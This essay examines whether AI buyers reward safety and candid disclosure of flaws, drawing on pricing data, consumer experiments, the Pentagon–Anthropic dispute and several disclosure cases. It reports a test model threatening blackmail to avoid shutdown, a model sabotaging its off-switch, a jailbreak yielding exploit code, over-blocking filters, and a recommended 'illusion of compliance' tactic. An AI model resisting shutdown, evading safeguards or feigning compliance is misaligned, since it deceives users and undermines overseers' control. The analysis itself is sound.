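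Distribution affects which AI model a firm uses, and a firm that takes whichever model its cloud provider promotes hasn't compared safeguards. Amazon committed to invest $8 billion in Anthropic and built Claude into its cloud service, the largest in the world, so many firms could start using Claude on data they already stored there. The consultancies Deloitte and Cognizant were helping to sell Claude to their clients. Anthropic warns in its stock-market filing that the big cloud companies also make competing models and could favour these on price, placement or integration, according to NDTV Profit.

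Price is more promising evidence. When Kahn wrote, rivals' models were considerably cheaper than Claude, and some Chinese ones were free, so Claude's customers were paying extra for something. Kahn's explanation was that most businesses would pay more for even a slight advantage in accuracy on essential tasks, though he thought this might change as the gap between models narrowed. There were also limits to what businesses would pay. Rob Thomas, IBM's chief commercial officer, said that a coding product his company was developing would not have been good enough without Claude, but would probably have been too expensive if IBM had built it on Claude alone.

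The third quarter of 2026 was a rough test of whether business customers care more about safety or performance. Anthropic's revenue rose 45% from the previous quarter to $16.8 billion, which thezvi considered poor by the company's own standards. He blamed a temporary dip in the quality of its models relative to OpenAI's, along with complaints about Fable's terms for retaining customers' data. If a reputation for safety were what attracted and held business customers, such a dip shouldn't have mattered much. Growth did slow, as one would expect if performance mattered more. But 45% is still fast growth, and thezvi noted claims that business is seasonally slow at that time of year, so the quarter is weak evidence either way. If the complaints about data did cost Anthropic sales, though, firms were choosing on data protection, and Anthropic lost by it.

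Many firms also use several models. Figma chose Claude for a tool that turns typed instructions into working apps, but kept OpenAI's and Google's models for other features. Such a company could pay for a well-protected model in its customer chatbot, where a failure would embarrass it, and use the cheapest model for everything else. Its demand for safety would then cover only part of its AI use.

Researchers could get better evidence by offering buyers the same model with stronger and weaker safeguards at different prices and recording which version they bought. If that isn't possible, they could ask purchasing managers to choose between pairs of hypothetical offers in which ability, price and safeguards vary independently.

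### What consumers will pay to avoid a data leak

Dario Amodei doesn't seem to expect consumers to reward safety the way he thinks businesses do. He told Kahn that companies serving consumers tend to make money from their users' attention through advertising, which gives them a reason to make their products addictive. He gave "AI slop" and "AI girlfriends" as the results. This seems to conflict with the idea that no customer wants a less safe product, although users can be drawn to a product without wanting it to be harmful.

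Researchers have studied consumers' preferences more directly than firms', using both stated and incentivised choices. A stated choice, such as a rating of how likely someone is to use a chatbot again, has no consequences for the participant. An incentivised choice affects the participant's pay or next task, as in the experiment on labels for household devices. The difference matters because people who say they care about privacy often give their data away for a small convenience.

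*The Data-Dollars Tradeoff* (Erlei, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which 610 people went on a simulated shopping trip with real money at stake, at 50 coins to the dollar. Participants could take a standard basket worth 20 coins, or let an AI system use their personal data to put together a basket worth 35. But the data might leak to a pricing algorithm, which would then charge them 30 coins more for something else. Some participants knew the chance of a leak was 30%, while others knew only that it was between 10% and 50%. A comparison group also handed over data but faced a random surcharge of the same size instead of a leak, so any difference between the groups would reflect a dislike of leaks and not just of losing money.

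When participants knew the odds, about half of each group used the AI. When the odds were vague, 56% of the surcharge group used it, compared with 42% of those who risked a leak of their preferences (such as their appetite for risk) and 34% of those who risked a leak of their gender, age and income. The difference between the two leak groups could be due to chance, but both used the AI significantly less than the surcharge group.

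This supports the case for disclosure. People seem to have been put off much more by not knowing how likely a leak was than by a known probability of a leak, even one that would be alarming in a real product. A developer that published a believable figure might win over some people who stay away because they have no figure.

Participants then bid up to 30 coins for a label that would remove the risk completely when they shopped again. The computer drew a random price, and anyone who had bid at least that much got the label at that price, so the best strategy was to bid what the label was worth to them. Nobody should have bid more than 15 coins, since beyond that the label would cost more than the personalised basket gained them. People who had used the AI bid 17.7 coins on average, or about 35 cents, and those who had avoided it bid 13.6. Erlei and colleagues had predicted that users would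 bid less than non-users, because users had already shown that the risk bothered them less. The researchers concluded that people wanted certainty enough to overpay for it.

There are two reasons to be careful with that conclusion. Bids in the surcharge group, where there was no leak to prevent, were about the same as in the privacy groups, so the bids mostly show that people will pay to avoid losing money. The theoretically correct bid of 15 was also the exact middle of the range, so someone who had no idea what the label was worth and picked a middling number would have looked almost perfectly rational.

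Participants showed concern for privacy itself only after learning that their data had leaked, when they raised their bids by roughly three to four coins. Those who learned that they had drawn the surcharge hardly changed theirs. The label was also perfect, which no real label for an AI product could be. Erlei and colleagues cite earlier field experiments in which many shoppers wouldn't pay even a modest premium for better privacy, so demand may be weaker outside the laboratory.

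### How people react to refusals and flattery

A data leak hurts the user, whereas users mostly experience safeguards against misuse as refusals, which people dislike. In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) had 480 Americans each rate eight exchanges with a chatbot. The researchers gave each participant a request and an innocent or malicious motive for it. One request was for classic jokes, either for a light-hearted coffee-table book or to find ones that could be turned against particular groups. The chatbot answered fully, refused flatly, refused with an explanation, offered a safer topic, or answered vaguely with nothing the user could act on.

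Participants rated every kind of refusal below a full answer, including on whether they would use the chatbot again. Flat refusals got the lowest ratings, while vague answers lowered ratings less than half as much. The motive participants were assigned made almost no difference overall. Those playing a malicious user reacted, if anything, worse to being rightly refused than those with an innocent purpose did to being wrongly refused.

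The participants were playing a part, and they reported their reactions to single answers that the researchers had screened to make sure they were harmless. They didn't see any harm that a refusal had prevented or have to choose between two products. Developers are also not trying to please real criminals. Still, the direction of the result is hardly surprising, and it means that a developer that adds safeguards against misuse should expect ordinary users to like its product less unless the safeguards rarely get in their way.

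Users minded the vague answer less than any other refusal, though it was the least candid, which is awkward for the idea that candour attracts customers. Zheng and colleagues describe it as "creating an illusion of compliance", because the model withholds the substance without admitting that it has refused. They recommend it, and found that leading models seldom used it. Users gave refusals with reasons some credit for transparency, but not enough to make up for the refusal.

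Customers may like some flaws, such as sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter users and agree with them even when they are wrong. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng et al., 2025; published in *Science* in 2026) compared a sycophantic model with a non-sycophantic one in conversations about disputes with other people. Participants who used the sycophantic model were less willing to repair the dispute. They also trusted the model more, rated its answers more highly and said they were more likely to return to it, so the market rewards sycophancy if consumers choose models this way.

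The evidence from incentivised choices is less discouraging. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026), 1,500 people made decisions about things like investing, forecasting share prices and giving money away, often after talking to a chatbot. One version of the chatbot had an ordinary level of sycophancy, and the researchers had told the other to be more sycophantic. The ordinary version was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it supported what the user was already inclined to do, and the more sycophantic version was 59 points more likely. Participants then chose whether to have the same chatbot or a different one for a later task, and some of them got the one they chose.

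Participants chose to keep the more flattering chatbot 1.5 percentage points less often, against an average of about 65%. They also found it slightly less useful and less enjoyable. The difference in choices could be due to chance, but there is no sign that participants wanted more flattery. They cared more about how good the model was, and chose the newer GPT-5.2 over the older GPT-4o by 5.6 percentage points.

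The two results conflict less than they appear to, because Cheng and colleagues compared flattery with no flattery, while Conlon and Schwardmann compared the ordinary amount with more. Conlon and Schwardmann's ordinary chatbot was already sycophantic, as were all 54 other models they tested from eight companies. Users may simply like roughly the amount of flattery they now get, and Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that developers have already tuned their models to provide that amount. The topic also matters, since someone describing a quarrel probably wants support more than someone forecasting a share price does.

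Ordinary sycophancy also did less damage than most experts had expected. Conversations with the ordinary chatbot moved people, on average, away from their initial leanings and made their answers more accurate on tasks that had a correct answer. The mildly flattering model that people prefer is therefore not always harmful, although Cheng and colleagues' study of quarrels suggests that it sometimes is.

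Warning people that a chatbot may be sycophantic changes what they think of it. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), 2,610 people discussed a dispute from their own lives with a chatbot that always took their side. Some saw no label. Others saw a banner saying only that the chatbot was AI, which had no detectable effect. The rest saw a warning that it might agree with them even when they were wrong, and some of these warnings added that this can harm relationships.

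Both explicit warnings slightly lowered participants' trust in the chatbot and their stated likelihood of returning to it. For the more effective warning, a randomly chosen person who had seen it would be less keen to return than one who hadn't about 54% of the time, where 50% would mean no effect. Neither warning reliably changed how far participants believed they were in the right, or how willing they were to make amends. Disclosure therefore shifted demand slightly in the direction the crash-test argument predicts, but it didn't protect people who kept using the chatbot. Participants couldn't switch to a less flattering chatbot, so the experiment can't show whether they would have chosen one.

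### A customer that wanted fewer limits

Daniela Amodei said that no customer asks for a less safe product, but within months the Pentagon became a large exception. It had given Anthropic a two-year, $200 million contract in July 2025 to develop prototypes, according to Kahn. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* recounts that the Pentagon later wanted Claude available for "all lawful uses", and that Anthropic objected to two of them, mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. After talks broke down, Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, publicly declared Anthropic a supply chain risk and issued the formal decision four days later, on 3 March 2026. The government normally reserves that label for companies tied to foreign adversaries.

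The government used two separate laws, so Anthropic brought two cases. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for the company on 27 August. She held that the Pentagon could stop buying Claude but couldn't punish Anthropic for refusing its terms and criticising it in public, according to *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026). On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, voted two to one to uphold Anthropic's designation as a supply chain risk under the other law. *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (ETV Bharat, 2026) reported that the Pentagon can therefore keep removing Claude from its systems and forbid contractors to use it in their work for the department. The ruling doesn't bar Claude from the rest of the federal government.

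In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. On 18 November, the government urged the court to refuse, arguing that the case raised no legal questions of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought a rehearing was likely because the court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

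Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, described the dispute as a customer's complaint. He said on CNBC on 20 November that Anthropic's terms of service kept the department from using Claude for work it needed done, according to Freedom Bunker's *Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). He said the terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development, which cover much more than the two uses at issue in the talks.

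One can defend Amodei's remark by saying that the Pentagon wanted a model that would follow orders, not a less safe one. To a commander, a model that refuses an order in the middle of an operation is the dangerous one. Jensen's test of whether the model does what you asked is close to the Pentagon's. The appeals court's majority accepted a version of this argument. It had no reason to doubt Anthropic's good intentions, but held that the Pentagon could reasonably fear that the company would design Claude to block tasks the department considered authorised and necessary.

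That defence works only if "safe" means safe for the buyer. Anthropic meant its limits to protect people who might be surveilled or targeted by a weapon, and who were not party to the contract. A customer asked Anthropic to remove those protections and, when it refused, tried to cut it off from other customers. At the least, the claim that nobody asks for fewer safeguards is false, because one of the richest buyers in the world did.

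It is less clear how badly the Pentagon wanted the limits gone. Freedom Bunker, citing CNBC, reported that the military used Claude to support operations in the Iran war even after the talks collapsed. Former officials also pointed to the Pentagon's continuing interest in Mythos, Anthropic's model with advanced hacking abilities. The Pentagon seems to have wanted the models' capabilities enough to accept the limits for a time while trying to remove them.

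The $200 million contract was a small loss. Spread evenly over two years, it comes to $25 million a quarter, or about 0.15% of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026. The effect on contractors could be much larger. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, warned that a company that supplies the Pentagon and uses Claude in that work now risks breaching its contracts. Such a company may drop Claude because the Pentagon dislikes the safeguards, even if the company itself likes them. Salesforce's clients similarly pushed it towards Anthropic, so big customers' preferences can move their suppliers towards Anthropic or away from it.

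Anthropic's openness about its safeguards also counted against it in this case. The majority cited its admission that it builds restrictions into Claude to stop it from doing certain tasks. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who dissented, thought the law wasn't aimed at "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", as quoted in Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*. Seventeen former national security officials told the court that the ruling would discourage developers from adopting safeguards, MeriTalk reported. The majority's opinion might also lead developers to say less about the safeguards they already have.

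### Reliability, data security and resistance to misuse

Demand is clearest for reliability. Firms pay more for small gains in accuracy, participants in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment preferred the better model when their choice had consequences, and the Pentagon objected to Claude because it might not perform when needed. A developer whose model invents facts less often can expect customers to notice and pay for the improvement.

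Customers also want data security, though the evidence is weaker. Clients in finance and health care pressed Salesforce for a secure model, by which they may have meant data security. In a study by Erlei and colleagues, participants gave up earnings to avoid an AI system when they couldn't tell how likely a leak was. It is unclear how much people would pay for privacy itself, apart from the money a leak might cost them.

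There is little sign that customers will pay for resistance to misuse. People in the consumer experiments disliked the refusals that such protection brings, though they were never offered a choice between a model that was easy to jailbreak and one that wasn't. The Pentagon wanted some limits removed. The main evidence that customers do value this resistance is Kahn's report that business customers liked how hard it was to push Claude past its safeguards. A firm has a selfish reason to care about this, because a prankster could embarrass it by getting the chatbot on its website to produce hate speech. The same safeguards might also stop someone who wants help with a weapon, in which case the firm's concern for its reputation would also protect the public.

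## Whether an admitted flaw wins trust or drives customers away

In Daniela Amodei's crash-test comparison, buyers trust a carmaker more after seeing the crash and hearing about the fix. Experiments on confession partly support this, but most of them compare a company that admits a flaw with one that gets caught. A company whose flaw nobody else knows about could also stay silent, and the flaw might never be discovered.

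### What a buyer infers from an admission

When a company admits a flaw, a buyer learns something about both the product and the company. Whether the buyer thinks better of the company depends on what kind of company they think would make such an admission.

Suppose half of all AI developers are careful and half are careless. One buyer believes 80% of careful developers would find and publish a flaw like this one, because they test hard and report honestly, and only 20% of careless ones would. When a developer publishes such a flaw, this buyer's estimate of the chance that the developer is careful rises from 50% to 80%. Another buyer believes careful developers seldom have such flaws to publish, so only 20% of them would publish one, compared with 40% of careless developers. The same report lowers this buyer's estimate from 50% to 33%. Both buyers are reasoning correctly from their beliefs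 about the industry, but few buyers have much evidence for either belief.

Fixing the flaw can win over even a buyer who distrusts the developer, because the product is now better. Comparing the model with its rivals also helps. If every leading model fails the same test, the buyer learns that the flaw is common and that one developer admitted it. It may also matter whether the developer disclosed the flaw before anyone else did, which psychologists have studied more than repairs or comparisons.

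### Experiments on confessing first

Psychologists call it "stealing thunder" when people reveal damaging information about themselves before somebody else can. In some early experiments with mock trials, jurors found a defendant more credible, and were less likely to convict, when the defence brought up the incriminating evidence before the prosecution did.

The tactic also works for companies, at least when the audience is students reading news stories. In one experiment, 65 students at a Dutch university read that an invented company's cholesterol drug could cause headaches. In one version the company announced this itself, and in the other an outside agency exposed it. The students could then order a free health check on CD-ROM from the same company. When the company had made the announcement, 59% ordered it, compared with 13% when the agency had exposed the problem. In two follow-up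 experiments, about a chemical spill in the Rhine and an insurer that had wrongly rejected its clients' claims, confessing helped only companies with a bad reputation. Students trusted a company with a good reputation about equally whether it confessed or was exposed.

Surprise probably explains this. People expect companies to protect themselves, so admitting a flaw makes a company look honest, and people least expect such an admission from a company with a bad reputation. If the same is true of AI, candour would help a distrusted developer more than it would help Anthropic, which many corporate customers already think well of. However, each of these experiments had fewer than 80 participants, and ordering a free disc is a much smaller commitment than signing a software contract.

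Claeys, Cauberghe and Pandelaere (2016) found in *Is old news no news?* that when an organisation had disclosed a crisis itself, participants paid less attention to later negative publicity, and the publicity they did notice did less harm to the organisation's reputation.

The content of the confession also matters. Vaughan-Johnston, Guyer and colleagues (2024), in *Disclosure and identification information increase the benefits of stealing thunder*, told 201 Canadian undergraduates about an anti-corruption politician whose team had accepted a donation from a banned source. Some students heard it from an oversight committee and others from the politician, who in some versions also explained why he was confessing or how his team had traced the donation. In pooled results from this and five similar experiments, some of them about doctors, both kinds of explanation made the confessor seem more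 trustworthy and credible, even when he did nothing to make amends, but neither made him seem more expert.

System cards give this sort of explanation when they describe how testers found each problem, so they could help a developer look honest. But a firm choosing an AI supplier also cares whether the supplier is competent, and in the experiments the extra detail didn't make people seem more competent. Vaughan-Johnston and colleagues add that an explanation can reflect badly on the person giving it, for example if it shows that they found the problem by chance because they had no regular safety checks.

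Anthropic's motive for admitting flaws is a more serious difficulty. *Weathering the crisis* (2016), by Lee, found that confessing first worked when people weren't explicitly aware that the message was meant to persuade them. It worked better on people who were already attached to the brand, and it didn't make the crisis seem less severe. Anthropic's leaders have said publicly that safety and openness about it help the company sell. Customers who have heard this know what the admissions are meant to achieve and may give the company less credit for them.

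It is also unclear whether these findings hold across cultures. In *Does Stealing Thunder Always Work?*, Zhou and Shin compared six pairs of real crises in Western and non-Western cultures and concluded that the tactic may not work in the same way, or as strongly, everywhere. This matters for leading AI developers because they sell to customers in most of the world.

#### Compared with saying nothing

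One early experiment did include a condition in which the damaging fact stayed hidden. Participants read about a politician seeking re-election, and they learned of a scandal from him, from a newspaper, or not at all. Those who heard it from him liked him almost as much as those who heard of no scandal. The result is encouraging for people who have to disclose a flaw, but it falls short of supporting Amodei's comparison, in which seeing the film makes the buyer like the carmaker more.

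Evidence from real companies gives less support for admitting flaws. Swanson, Tse and Files studied firms that had to correct their published accounts. When firms made the correction less prominent in their press releases, their share prices fell less and they were less likely to be sued for securities fraud, according to Insurance Journal (2009). The researchers suggested that regulators should standardise such announcements, because firms were benefiting from making them less prominent. Share-price studies of product recalls have had mixed results on whether companies that act early do better than those that wait.

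As a rough calculation, suppose a flaw would cost a company $10 million in lost business if an outsider exposed it, and $4 million if the company admitted it first. Admitting it is cheaper on average if the chance of exposure is above 40%. Thousands of people try to jailbreak every popular model, so the chance may well be that high for an easy jailbreak. It is much lower for something strange that a model did once in an internal test, and admissions of that kind have produced some of the worst headlines.

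### The blackmail test

In May 2025 Anthropic launched its model Claude Opus 4 along with a 120-page system card. In one test described in the card, testers gave the model access to the emails of an invented company. The model learned from the emails that a newer AI system was about to replace it, and that the engineer behind the decision was having an affair. When the testers prompted it to consider the long-term consequences of its situation, it frequently threatened to expose the affair if the engineer shut it down. In another test the model alerted the authorities that somebody was using it unethically.

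The testers had designed the blackmail scenario to force a choice between accepting shutdown and resorting to manipulation. The result was a good reason to worry about how such a model might behave under pressure, but it gave little indication of how often anything similar would happen in an ordinary office. Little of this context reached the headlines. *When an AI model misbehaves, the public deserves to know* (Goldman, 2025) quoted headlines that the model "will scheme" and had "resorted to blackmail". Anthropic also faced a backlash on social media over the model's "ratting behavior", and some people said the results made users distrust both the model and the company.

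The experiments suggest that the disclosure should have gone better than it did. Anthropic reported the behaviour before anyone else did and explained how it had found it. It also launched the model under stricter safety protocols than any earlier model, although some critics didn't find these reassuring enough. A protocol is harder to picture than a reinforced car door, and saying that a model is being watched more closely is a weaker claim than saying that the flaw has been fixed.

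The disclosure also came without a comparison to other models. Within days, Palisade Research, a firm that studies dangerous AI capabilities, reported that OpenAI's o3 model had sabotaged a mechanism meant to switch it off, even after being explicitly told to allow the shutdown. Readers of both reports could reasonably conclude that the problem wasn't unique to Claude. But the tests differed, so they couldn't show which model was safer, and people who had read only about Claude had no reason to suspect other models.

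Goldman defended the decision to publish, arguing that hiding test results would create mistrust and slow adoption, since large companies and startups were building these models into their own products. But she didn't think it helped if people began to wonder whether their chatbot was plotting against them, and she admitted that nobody had yet worked out how to publish such results with enough context for the public to understand them.

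She also quoted a different defence from Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, who said that the people who need this information are those trying to keep the technology from doing major unintended harm, and called them "a minority in the world". On his view, a system card is worth publishing if a few hundred researchers and officials can use it, even if the company loses some sales. This seems the stronger defence, but it gives a company no commercial reason to keep publishing.

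Business customers don't appear to have left. Anthropic's number of large accounts was still rising fast later that year. That rules out a collapse but little else, because customers also got a better model during those months.

### A safeguard that users couldn't see

When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, some of the model's safeguards restricted its use for developing other advanced language models, and users couldn't tell when these had taken effect. AI researchers and developers immediately objected. Anthropic first defended the restriction, then told Fortune (2026) that it had "made the wrong tradeoff" and would make the safeguards visible.

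The software developer Simon Willison posted Anthropic's explanation on his blog (Willison, 2026). Anthropic said that users can probe a safeguard they can see, so a visible one has to be robust, and that takes time. An invisible safeguard can be narrower, which had let the company release the model quickly while blocking very few harmless requests. From then on, users would see each time the system passed a request to Opus 4.8, an older model. Anthropic warned that the system might also block more harmless requests.

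So users objected to the secrecy even though it had come with less over-blocking. This gives the trust premise some support, because it suggests that people punish concealment when they discover it. But these users had discovered a hidden limit on a product they were paying for, which is a more personal grievance than a hidden danger to strangers. Earlier in the year, developers had also accused Anthropic of quietly changing its coding tool in ways that worsened its performance. Customers may hold a company that advertises its openness to a higher standard.

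### The suspension of Fable 5

Within days this dispute looked minor. Fable 5 has the same underlying model as Mythos 5, which Anthropic gave only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive security work. Anthropic considered Fable 5 safe enough for general release because it had much stronger safeguards. Researchers at Amazon found a way past those safeguards, and the model then identified a number of software vulnerabilities. In one case it wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit one.

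Amazon, though a major investor in Anthropic, called Trump administration officials about the finding on the night of Thursday 11 June, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, which relies heavily on unnamed sources. At least five other companies also called officials that night or the next morning. An official said the administration spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the government gave the company 90 minutes to take the models down and wouldn't describe the threat. Amazon declined to discuss the details.

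The formal order arrived at 5:21 that afternoon, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It used export controls to bar every foreign national from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including those living in the United States or working at Anthropic. A US official confirmed to Bloomberg Government (2026) that the Commerce Department had sent the order. Anthropic couldn't reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

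Mythos 5 returned first, on 26 June, for some American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Its users had had it for about three days before losing access for almost 19 days.

#### How serious was the jailbreak?

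Anthropic told the administration that the jailbreak was fairly simple and that other models could do the same things. It later gave its evidence in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). In Anthropic's tests, several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model tested, even Anthropic's own small Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration of an attack.

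Anthropic also said that Amazon's researchers had bypassed only the safety margin, where its filters block probably harmless requests as a precaution. If so, the jailbreak gave attackers nothing new and would score 0 on the draft severity scale. But Anthropic and its partners, including Amazon, drafted that scale in response to this dispute, so the score wouldn't be an independent assessment.

Katie Moussouris, the bug-bounty specialist, agreed with Anthropic after reading Amazon's report. She told Axios that the government's response "seems way out of line with what's actually in the research report", and that the researchers had asked the questions any defender would ask. She runs her own security company, but Anthropic had given her the report.

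The government's side argued more about the model and the company than about the finding. One official said the administration didn't regard other models as national security threats because none exceeded the bar Mythos had set. A source familiar with the government's thinking said Anthropic had been "overly confident", and that none of this would have happened if the company had fixed the problem or paused access instead of dismissing the report as isolated.

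Anthropic's account of what the jailbreak did seems more convincing. If a small, cheap model can write the same code, Fable 5 added nothing to an attacker's abilities. The official's worry is still reasonable, because a harmless demonstration can reveal a gap that somebody might later use to reach Mythos's full abilities. The government's AI testing centre examined the safeguards from before and after the change and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. Confirmation from the centre itself would count heavily in Anthropic's favour.

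#### A repair that customers disliked

Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. The filter also blocks harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Users had already complained at the first release that the model was too restrictive, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban*.

It-daily's *False Positives* described some of the complaints. In one documented case, the system would look for unused code only after switching to the older model. Words such as "security" or "unsafe" in a project's files could cause a block, a particular nuisance in the programming language Rust, where "unsafe" is an ordinary keyword. Biologists had similar trouble. Anthropic said it had known its biology safeguards would frustrate legitimate users, and accepted this because misuse could be catastrophic.

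The crash-test comparison doesn't hold here, because a carmaker that strengthens a door after a bad test improves the car for its buyer. Anthropic's new filter protects people whose systems a hacker might attack, while causing more interruptions for the programmer who pays for the model. A company can't expect to win customers over by admitting a flaw and fixing it if they experience the fix as a fault.

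#### Who imposed the cost

After a business partner reported a flaw in Fable 5 to the government, the government imposed controls that led Anthropic to withdraw the model from everyone, including customers who fully trusted the company and would have kept using it. The suspension therefore provides almost no evidence of how buyers respond to news of a jailbreak.

This case does show some of the risks that a candid developer runs. Anthropic had warned at the launch that it is probably impossible to make any model fully resistant to jailbreaks, but the warning gave it no visible protection once someone had found a specific jailbreak. In the experiments, whoever confessed revealed a particular fault, and a general warning that faults are likely may earn much less credit. Anthropic had also described Mythos as better at hacking than all but the most skilled human experts, which may have made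 officials quicker to act. Another developer could reasonably decide to say less about what its models can do, or to be more careful about which partners it lets test them.

Anthropic, by contrast, promised to tell the government quickly about significant jailbreaks and to give officials earlier access to its most capable models. That may well be wise, but it is partly meant to reassure a government that can shut the product down, which is a different incentive from winning customers.

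### The summer's incidents and the sales figures

In July and August 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed incidents in which their models had gone beyond the limits of a test. OpenAI followed its admission about the Hugging Face attack with an account of its pause in training and its new controls. This is close to what Daniela Amodei recommends, which is to announce the repair alongside the failure. OpenAI's disclosure was also less voluntary than a system card, because Hugging Face could report the attack itself, leaving OpenAI little prospect of keeping it quiet.

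Anthropic's sales kept growing, with third-quarter revenue up 45% from a base of about $11.6 billion. The quarter began the day Fable 5 returned and included the summer's disclosures, so customers clearly did not leave in large numbers.

Anthropic should have expected to earn more in the third quarter anyway, because Fable 5, its best new model, was on sale for all of it and for only about three days of the second. Nobody knows how much the company would have earned without the bad news, so the increase doesn't show whether candour helped or hurt. If revenue would otherwise have grown by 55%, the bad news cost Anthropic about $1.2 billion, but if it would have grown by only 40%, the company gained about $600 million.

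News outlets also report estimates of AI companies' annualised revenue, which scale a short period's sales up to a full year. These estimates often come from unnamed sources and don't show which customers came or went, so they are even less useful for working out when customers' behaviour changed. Customers might also have stayed because they had no safer alternative. When two leading developers disclose incidents in the same summer, a customer gains little safety by switching from one to the other.

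People can also keep using a product they don't trust. *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (2026) studied people in countries including Germany and the United States. Among those who felt AI let them do more, its errors didn't significantly change how much they used it, even when the errors had consequences. One participant said, "Trust can't be broken because I never had it in the first place." Another, a German, used chatbots for translation in her legal practice even though she had trouble telling their wrong answers from right ones.

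Many firms use models from several companies, and studying them could provide much better evidence. After a disclosure, a researcher could measure how much of their work these firms moved to another supplier over the next few weeks, and compare firms that had heard the news with similar firms that hadn't. Developers and cloud providers hold most of the data needed.

### Public trust in 2026

While sales grew, public opinion of AI got worse. In a Gallup survey cited by Gioino, nearly half of Americans under 30 said AI does more harm than good, up sharply from a year earlier, and trust in how businesses use AI fell after rising for two years. A Quinnipiac poll found that more than three-quarters of Americans trust AI only sometimes or rarely, even though more were using it. Pew found that half of American adults were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life and only 10% were more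 excited, according to The Next Web's *Dario Amodei admits AI companies have not delivered on their promises*.

Critics say the industry's own warnings frighten the public. "They're scaring the bejeezus out of the public," David Sacks said of AI chief executives in March, as quoted in Axios' *AI CEOs are scaring America* (2026). Gioino argued more subtly that by constantly linking Anthropic with safety, Dario Amodei implies that the whole AI industry is unsafe, which also reflects badly on his own company.

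Amodei replied in August that people distrust companies, governments and the technology industry in general. Ma (2026), in *Dario Amodei admits AI suffers from a crisis of trust*, quoted him as saying that people "always suspect that we are cooking up some new way to screw them over". In the same post, which Willison reproduced in part, Amodei said the causes go back decades and called AI "just the latest iteration". He argued that being honest about risks harms public trust no more than ignoring them, and perhaps less, because people instinctively understand that the risks are real. He also said that short social media clips make him sound gloomier than his essays do.

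The Pew figures partly support him. In 2021, when Pew first asked the question, 37% of adults were already more concerned than excited. Anthropic had not yet released a product, and most of the warnings Sacks had in mind came later, so the warnings can't explain all of the concern. They might explain part of the rise to 50%, but AI also spread through workplaces and schools over those years, and the trend alone isn't enough to separate the possible causes. As reported, none of these polls asked people whether they had read a company's admission or what they made of it.

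An individual warning can reach many people. In September a junior employee who had been at Anthropic for four months warned that AI could end humanity, and the warning drew 142 million views on X, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). That figure doesn't measure how many viewers changed their minds. Axios reported that the AI companies were already worried that the public disliked their technology, and didn't know how to show its benefits amid so many horror stories.

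The experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues is one of the few that isolate the effect of a warning. Their banners about sycophancy lowered trust in the chatbot by 0.1 to 0.2 standard deviations, a small change, and if anything hurt its perceived honesty more than its perceived competence. The banners had no detectable effect on whether people felt that the chatbot understood and cared about them. This fits the critics' view that warnings reduce trust somewhat, but it gives little reason to think they could make trust collapse. The researchers wrote the banners, so participants had no company to credit for being candid, and the banners didn't mention any fix for the problem.

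Amodei's diagnosis complicates his sister's argument, because people who think AI companies are out to cheat them have reason to suspect a company's confession as well. Yet the Dutch experiments found that confession most helped companies with bad reputations, because nobody expected it of them. Lee's results suggest that the benefit depends on whether people see the confession as a sales technique, which for most of the public may depend on who discloses the flaw. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), recent polling suggests that Americans would rather have independent experts evaluate AI systems than the companies or the government.

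## Harm to people who are not the customer

A buyer who trusts a developer completely may still refuse to pay for a safeguard that protects other people. Customers can learn from a disclosure how easily a model helps a hacker, but most of them won't be the hacker's victims. Euro NCAP's first pedestrian scores showed a similar gap in cars, which protected their occupants better than the pedestrians they hit.

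### Who gets hurt when a model fails

Third-party harm falls on people who neither buy nor sell an AI product, unlike customer harm, which falls on the person or firm that buys or uses it. Many of the AI harms people worry about are at least partly third-party harms.

| Harm | Who mostly bears it | What a fully informed buyer gains from a safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Invented facts | The user who relies on them | Most of the benefit |
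| Leaked data | The buyer, or its clients, patients and staff | Most of the benefit if the data is its own, less if it belongs to others |
| Fraud | The people the fraudster deceives | Little, unless fraudsters target the buyer |
| Help with cyberattacks | The attacker's targets and people who depend on them | Little, unless attackers target the buyer |
| Help with weapons | The public | Almost nothing |
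| Loss of control of an AI system | Potentially everyone, including future generations | Almost nothing |

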